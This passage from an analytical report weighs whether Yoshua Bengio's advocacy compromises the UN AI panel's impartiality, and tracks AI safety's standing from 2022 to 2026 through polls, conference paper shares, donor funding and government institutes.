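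Shared authorship already gives some protection. Four of the 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, so the members' interests differ. Well-known sceptics have also helped write the Report. This protection is imperfect, because a co-chair has more influence than an ordinary member and because several people from Bengio's own institute, Mila, contributed to the preliminary report, as Mila noted. Maria Ressa, his co-chair, is independent of LawZero, but she is also an advocate, for press freedom and the integrity of information. The members evidently did not think that campaigning disqualified a scientist or a journalist from leading them.

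One argument for Bengio speaking out is that the three executives who spoke alongside him at the Security Council all ran AI companies. He also knows the evidence better than almost any legislator, and an expert who has concluded that people are in danger has a strong reason to say what he thinks would help. Similarly, a doctor on a drug safety committee isn't expected to stay silent about smoking.

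But others could make the case for licences. Hinton and Russell share most of Bengio's views and chair neither assessment, so they could do it without attaching the UN Panel's name. Bengio's title lends the campaign authority, but campaigning under it could make the assessments seem less impartial. He could easily reduce that risk by saying each time that he was speaking for himself and by mentioning LawZero whenever he recommended safe-by-design AI.

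The climate panel had a similar problem. In 2002 the United States backed Rajendra Pachauri for chair against the outspoken incumbent, Robert Watson, whom the oil industry disliked. But Pachauri also expressed views on policy. In 2009 he said that he could take no position as chair on a strict target for carbon dioxide, but that he supported it as a human being. He also ran a research institute in Delhi, and critics accused him of conflicts of interest. A 2010 review by the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, warned the panel's leaders against straying into advocacy and recommended a conflict-of-interest policy, which the panel adopted the following year. The panel kept its place in climate negotiations, but it needed new rules for a problem that the UN Panel could have anticipated.

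### Whether anyone has trusted the assessments less

No government appears to have cited Bengio's campaigning as a reason to distrust the Report or the UN Panel. The United States withheld support from the 2026 edition of the Report and voted against the UN Panel's members, but its stated objections at the UN were to overreach and regulation. Both decisions came in February 2026, seven months before the Security Council speech, so only his earlier advocacy could have influenced them. A chair who asks for licences and treaties may make it easier for Washington to dismiss an assessment as a step towards global regulation, but that is a guess about how officials reason.

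Scientists have given better evidence, and it mostly favours Bengio. He had been campaigning for three years when the UN Panel's members elected him, so they knew about his advocacy. But they have not had to vote on him again since he began calling for people to leave AI companies, some of which employ members of the Panel.

The published distrust comes from a fairly small group. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* mentions Bengio's existential-risk advocacy while criticising the preliminary report, and the two articles by Tucker and colleagues appeared in the same outlet. One of those colleagues, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so these writers are not hostile to the project. They disclosed that connection, and the editors disclosed that Tech Policy Press has received money from the Omidyar Network,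 which also supports the UN Panel. In July, Tucker and colleagues made five recommendations about methods, transparency and funding, none of which was to replace a co-chair.

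## What measures of the field's standing show from 2023 to 2026

Polls, funding estimates and counts of research papers give patchy evidence of whether the wider world takes AI safety more seriously than it did in 2022, but they are better evidence than a dispute among experts about the UN Panel. The polls and paper counts include series that run from before 2023 to 2026. The several funding estimates don't quite agree, and the data on news coverage are the worst.

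Dividing each measure's level a year after its peak by its level at the peak gives a ratio for comparing the measures. A ratio of 0.5 means that the measure fell by half. If Downs's issue-attention cycle applies to AI, the ratio should be low for attention and higher for whatever people built while attention was high.

### News coverage

In *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish press, coders sorted articles about AI by whether they argued about short-term risks, long-term risks or neither. The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release. Articles on short-term risks accounted for most of the increase, while those on long-term risks rose only modestly. Most articles did not focus on an argument about risk.

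The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a database built from news reports, covers many countries. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Their share can fall while attention to them rises because AI news of every kind has grown. The OECD working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides the reports into 14 themes and finds some growing, some fluctuating, and some declining.

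This evidence can't be used to calculate a persistence ratio for coverage of AI risk. That would require a monthly count, from 2022 to 2026, of articles mentioning extinction or loss of control, using the same newspapers and search terms throughout. Without that count, the claim that the media lost interest in 2024 may be plausible, but it is only an impression.

Attention was high again in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. One of his posts had 24 million views within two days, and the story soon dominated headlines and cable news, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026). Coxon had neither a Turing Award nor an institution, but his inside knowledge was enough to get him a hearing. This suggests that by 2026 the subject no longer needed someone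 of Bengio's eminence to reach the news. It's too early to tell how long the attention will last.

### Public opinion

The longest opinion series comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks Americans how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that the share who are more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. The 2026 figure comes from a June survey of 3,488 adults. After the jump in 2023, the share stayed close to its new level, averaging 51% over the next three years, which gives a persistence ratio of 0.98 (51 divided by 52).

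Although the total held steady, however, concern moved in opposite directions among younger and older adults. The share who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30, but fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Pew's question also covers every kind of worry, so people who fear for their jobs count as concerned even if they have never heard of loss of control. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

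Gallup's results are less steady. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI*. In a Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The public was therefore already turning against AI before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in that July.

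YouGov asks how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth", a question much closer to Bengio's subject. In April 2023, 19% of 20,810 adults were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned. The combined 46% is the highest figure in the published results from 2023 to 2025.

The ratio requires a figure for April 2024, but the nearest polls came seven and 19 months after the peak. In November 2023, 43% of 1,989 adults were concerned (YouGov (2023)), which gives 43 ÷ 46, or 0.93. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports that 36% of 1,110 adults were concerned around the end of November 2024, which gives 0.78. If concern fell steadily between those two polls, it was about 40% in April 2024, and the one-year ratio is 40 ÷ 46, or 0.87.

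Public fear of extinction from AI declined somewhat over the first year, declined further, and then recovered. YouGov reported 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. The June poll had 1,112 respondents and a margin of error of about 4 points, so the 6-point rise is barely more than chance would produce. By September 2026, a majority of Americans saw a risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The question's wording seems to differ from YouGov's, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

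The order of events casts doubt on the view that warnings moved the public. The share of Americans who told YouGov they feared extinction peaked after the pause letter but before the extinction statement. Between April and November 2023, Bengio signed that statement and testified in the Senate, and Sunak held his summit, yet the share was 3 points lower in November than in April. If the extinction statement changed minds, it more likely influenced officials, who quoted it, than the general public.

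These polls are all American. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic*, combined a survey that followed Dutch people over time with an analysis of news about ChatGPT. They point out that evidence on the media's role in such panics is still scarce. A similar study of catastrophic risk would link coverage with opinion much better than comparing American polls with Swedish newspapers does.

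### AI researchers

Researchers' views changed earlier than the public's, and mostly before Bengio's public warnings. In 2016, 47% of researchers surveyed wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, reported 68%, though it defined safety differently from the 2016 survey. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, and 70% wanted safety to have a higher priority.

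AI Impacts also asked researchers how likely advanced AI was to have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The median answer was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, while the share who put the chance at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The mean answer to a more direct question about extinction barely changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, which makes the two years harder to compare. Still, the figures show no sign that researchers became more worried in the year that two of the field's founders became more worried.

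Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, refused to take part in the survey because he thought many questions assumed the perspective of people who fear doom, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds in AI Impacts' methodology FAQ that the invitation doesn't mention risk, and that 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. Researchers who said they had given little thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

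That is a good reply to the charge that worried people inflated the result, though a response rate of 15% leaves room for other kinds of bias, and Dietterich, for one, stayed out because of his opinions. The objection matters less for measuring change, because a slanted question can still show a rise if it stays the same from year to year, and this one showed none.

The larger difficulty is that this series stops before the Report existed, because Grace had still not published the results of the 2024 survey in October 2025. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% chose faster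 progress. Opinion may well have shifted a lot in three years, but asking which speed would make people optimistic is different from asking whether to stop, and the new survey may have reached different people.

### Research papers

Researchers' publications are better evidence than their answers to polls, because a paper takes months of work. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on LessWrong, covers every paper accepted from 2019 to 2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. A language model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers as AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts.

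| Conference year | Safety share | Papers on safety, out of all accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 of 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 of 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 of 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 of 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 of 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 of 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 of 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 of 11,979 |

There is no peak here to measure from, so the best comparison starts in 2023, the year of YouGov's peak. In 2024 the safety share was 2.7 times its 2023 level, while public fear of extinction was about 0.87 times its 2023 level. By 2025 the safety share was at 4.0 times and public fear at 0.93. The difference in direction is real, but the size of the gap means little, because public fear started at 46% and could not quadruple, while the safety share started at 1.5% and easily could. Public fear is also only an indirect measure of attention, since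 people can stay worried about a subject that newspapers have stopped covering.

The growth began before 2023, so part of it would probably have happened anyway. From 2019 to 2022 the safety share grew by about 42% a year. At that pace it would have reached 3.9% in 2026, about half the actual share. That estimate is uncertain because the trend starts from nine papers, and a trend that starts in 2020 gives only 1.8%. On either trend, something sped up the field's growth considerably after 2022.

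Much of this work is only loosely related to the dangers Bengio fears. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounts for 657 of the safety papers, and alignment training methods for 457. Companies want much of this research because models that follow instructions sell better. Only 48 papers, or 2%, fall under scheming and deception, control, or "model organisms" (models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study them). The conference count also excludes workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where safety researchers publish a lot of their work.

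The best sign of the field's durability in these figures is that most of its growth comes from people outside the small, donor-funded community that started it. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available had one, or 16%. The people outside that community probably wouldn't all stop if a donor or a famous advocate withdrew. Mila is the leading organisation on 46 papers, more than any other except the training programme MATS, though the classifier applied a looser standard to Mila than to the companies.

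Broader counts also show that the rise started early. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found a significant increase in research from 2015. *The state of global AI safety research*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-tracking project, counted about 30,000 safety-related articles for 2017 to 2022, using a definition that includes fairness and data poisoning. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found that the annual number of safety articles grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, but that they still made up only about 2% of all AI research.

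The number of full-time workers also grew, from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, according to rough estimates made with the same method. Technical posts rose from 300 to 600, and posts in other areas, such as policy, rose from 100 to 500. The faster growth in non-technical posts fits with governments having become interested, though it doesn't show who interested them.

### Money

Funding for AI safety hardly rose in the year after the warnings, at least by one narrow count. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* covers grants for research on the risks of advanced AI and leaves out work on fairness, privacy and jobs. Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, spent about $46 million in 2023 and $63.6 million in 2024. Spending by Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund fell from about $30 million to $13.2 million. Together they gave $76 million in 2023 and $77 million in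 2024. The overview estimates that all the donors it counts gave $111 million in 2024. Effective altruist groups had earlier estimated about $9 million for 2017 and $40 million for 2019.

According to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These totals depend heavily on what is counted, as the 2024 figure is 2.6 times the narrower count for the same donor and year.

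The entries in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of donors, add up to roughly $550 million in funding for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion expected for 2026. These totals include guesses for smaller donors, and some double counting because donors fund each other. More than half of the 2026 total would come from Coefficient Giving, and another $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which made no safety grants in 2025.

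Growth on that scale suggests that the field's standing among funders has changed, but the growth depends on very few people. The FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, so a ratio calculated that summer would have looked very good. The fund shut down in November, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt, and many grantees had to return money.

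Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for its urgency. The first is that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner. Its head of AI grantmaking does too, because of rapid progress, coding agents and AI companies' revenue growth. The second is that the foundation wants organisations to be ready for a wave of new donations. Public warnings and international assessments are not among these reasons, though they may have influenced the experts.

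There is no comparable series for government funding. Britain announced £100 million for its taskforce in 2023. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on safety research over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. LawZero's commitment of up to C$300 million came in 2026. These announcements cover different periods and purposes, and a yearly total of what governments spent would be far more useful.

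### 2025 as a stress test

The standing of AI safety did not collapse in 2025, even though a new American administration was suspicious of the word "safety" and governments around the world wanted economic growth from AI. This suggests that the field's standing rested on more than the alarm of 2023.

The summits had already begun to change their theme. Bletchley hosted an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023, and Seoul added innovation and inclusion to the agenda in May 2024. Paris held an "AI Action Summit" in February 2025, where Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. India followed with an "AI Impact Summit" in February 2026. Bengio's team continued to raise safety by publishing the Report shortly before the Paris and India summits, though the hosts had dropped the word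 from the titles.

Three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on security threats and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre still kept the job of making voluntary testing agreements with companies and checking models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons.

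Both institutes therefore dropped "safety" from their names but kept much of their work. The change was a real defeat for people worried about discrimination, at least in Britain. It was a smaller one for Bengio, since the British institute went on studying loss of control, funding alignment research and running the Report's secretariat.

Calculating a persistence ratio for the institutes would require each one's spending and staff numbers for the year before and the year after it was renamed. Budget announcements can't replace these figures, because Britain's £100 million was initial funding for several years and Congress provided "up to" $10 million for the American institute in 2024. The surviving programmes show that neither government closed its institute, but they don't show how much capacity either institute lost.

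In 2025, two governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, but the number of safety papers at the three conferences doubled, as did Coefficient Giving's commitments. Researchers and donors evidently did not follow the governments' lead. Support wavered among governments, the audience Bengio's Report was written to serve.

### The renewed government interest of 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under what *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes as an export-control directive. The order came more than five weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the summer's incidents can't explain it. A government might also restrict access by nationality to protect a valuable technology, so the order is better evidence that the government thought the models were powerful than that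 it had accepted the safety field's arguments.

The forecasters had finished their survey shortly before the order. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. The American order didn't count as such a restriction because the models had already been released. The forecasts provide a baseline for later years, but there is no 2022 figure for comparison.

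American security professionals were also uneasy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for the sake of leading the world in AI. The respondents included former under-secretaries and retired generals or admirals. The Future of Life Institute, which has a position on the matter, supported the survey, so a second survey by a group without one would be useful.

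After the incidents, Germany and Canada made their promise to LawZero, the Security Council met, and 32 states called for control of frontier models. In November, a summit in Bridgetown again had the word "safety" in its title. Whether this interest is more durable than the interest in 2023 will depend on budgets and laws that don't exist yet.

### Bengio's dates beside the figures

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
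|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | No public warnings yet | Open letters, Senate testimony, named chair of the Report | Interim Report (May) | First full Report (January), LawZero (June) | Second full Report and UN Panel (February), LawZero's government funding (September) |
| More concerned than excited (McClain and Park) | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | – | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 36% (November–December) | 37% (March), 43% (June) | – |
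| Safety share of conference papers (*How much of ML research is about AI safety*) | 1.0% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 8.3% |
| Commitments by the largest donor (Coefficient Giving) | – | – | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |

The rises in these columns are hard to attribute to particular things Bengio did. An annual survey shows only one jump between 2022 and 2023, with no way to separate the effects of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the open letters. More frequent polls, such as YouGov's, help only a little, because the warnings followed the products so closely.

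Timing can sometimes rule out a cause, though. The largest proportional jump in safety papers came between 2023 and 2024. Authors had to submit the last of the 2024 papers, those for NeurIPS, in May of that year, within days of the interim Report's publication, so the Report had practically nothing to do with that jump. Bengio's warnings could have contributed, since most of those authors began their projects after the spring of 2023. The arrival of capable language models that any university group could download and experiment on could also have contributed, since it made work on jailbreaks and interpretability far easier.

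The jump in public concern in Pew's polls also predates all three of his newer institutions, as does the rise in researchers' support for safety work. The number of papers in 2025 and 2026 and the amount of funding did grow after the Report and LawZero existed. But LawZero had about 30 employees in February 2026, too few to account for more than a small fraction of 999 papers. Funding began to surge in the year LawZero launched, but Coefficient Giving had been funding the field for a decade and was one of LawZero's first backers, so donors' growing support may have helped LawZero get started, rather than LawZero prompting that support.

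If Bengio's prominence had drawn researchers into the field, the effect might have appeared first in Canada. In ETO's *AI safety*, the annual number of safety articles with a Canadian author grew by 137% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 139% for Germany, 119% for Britain, 66% for the United States and 365% for China. Canada's growth does not stand out. This is a weak test, because the figures end before LawZero opened and researchers abroad read Bengio too, but a large effect on Canadian research might have been visible in them.
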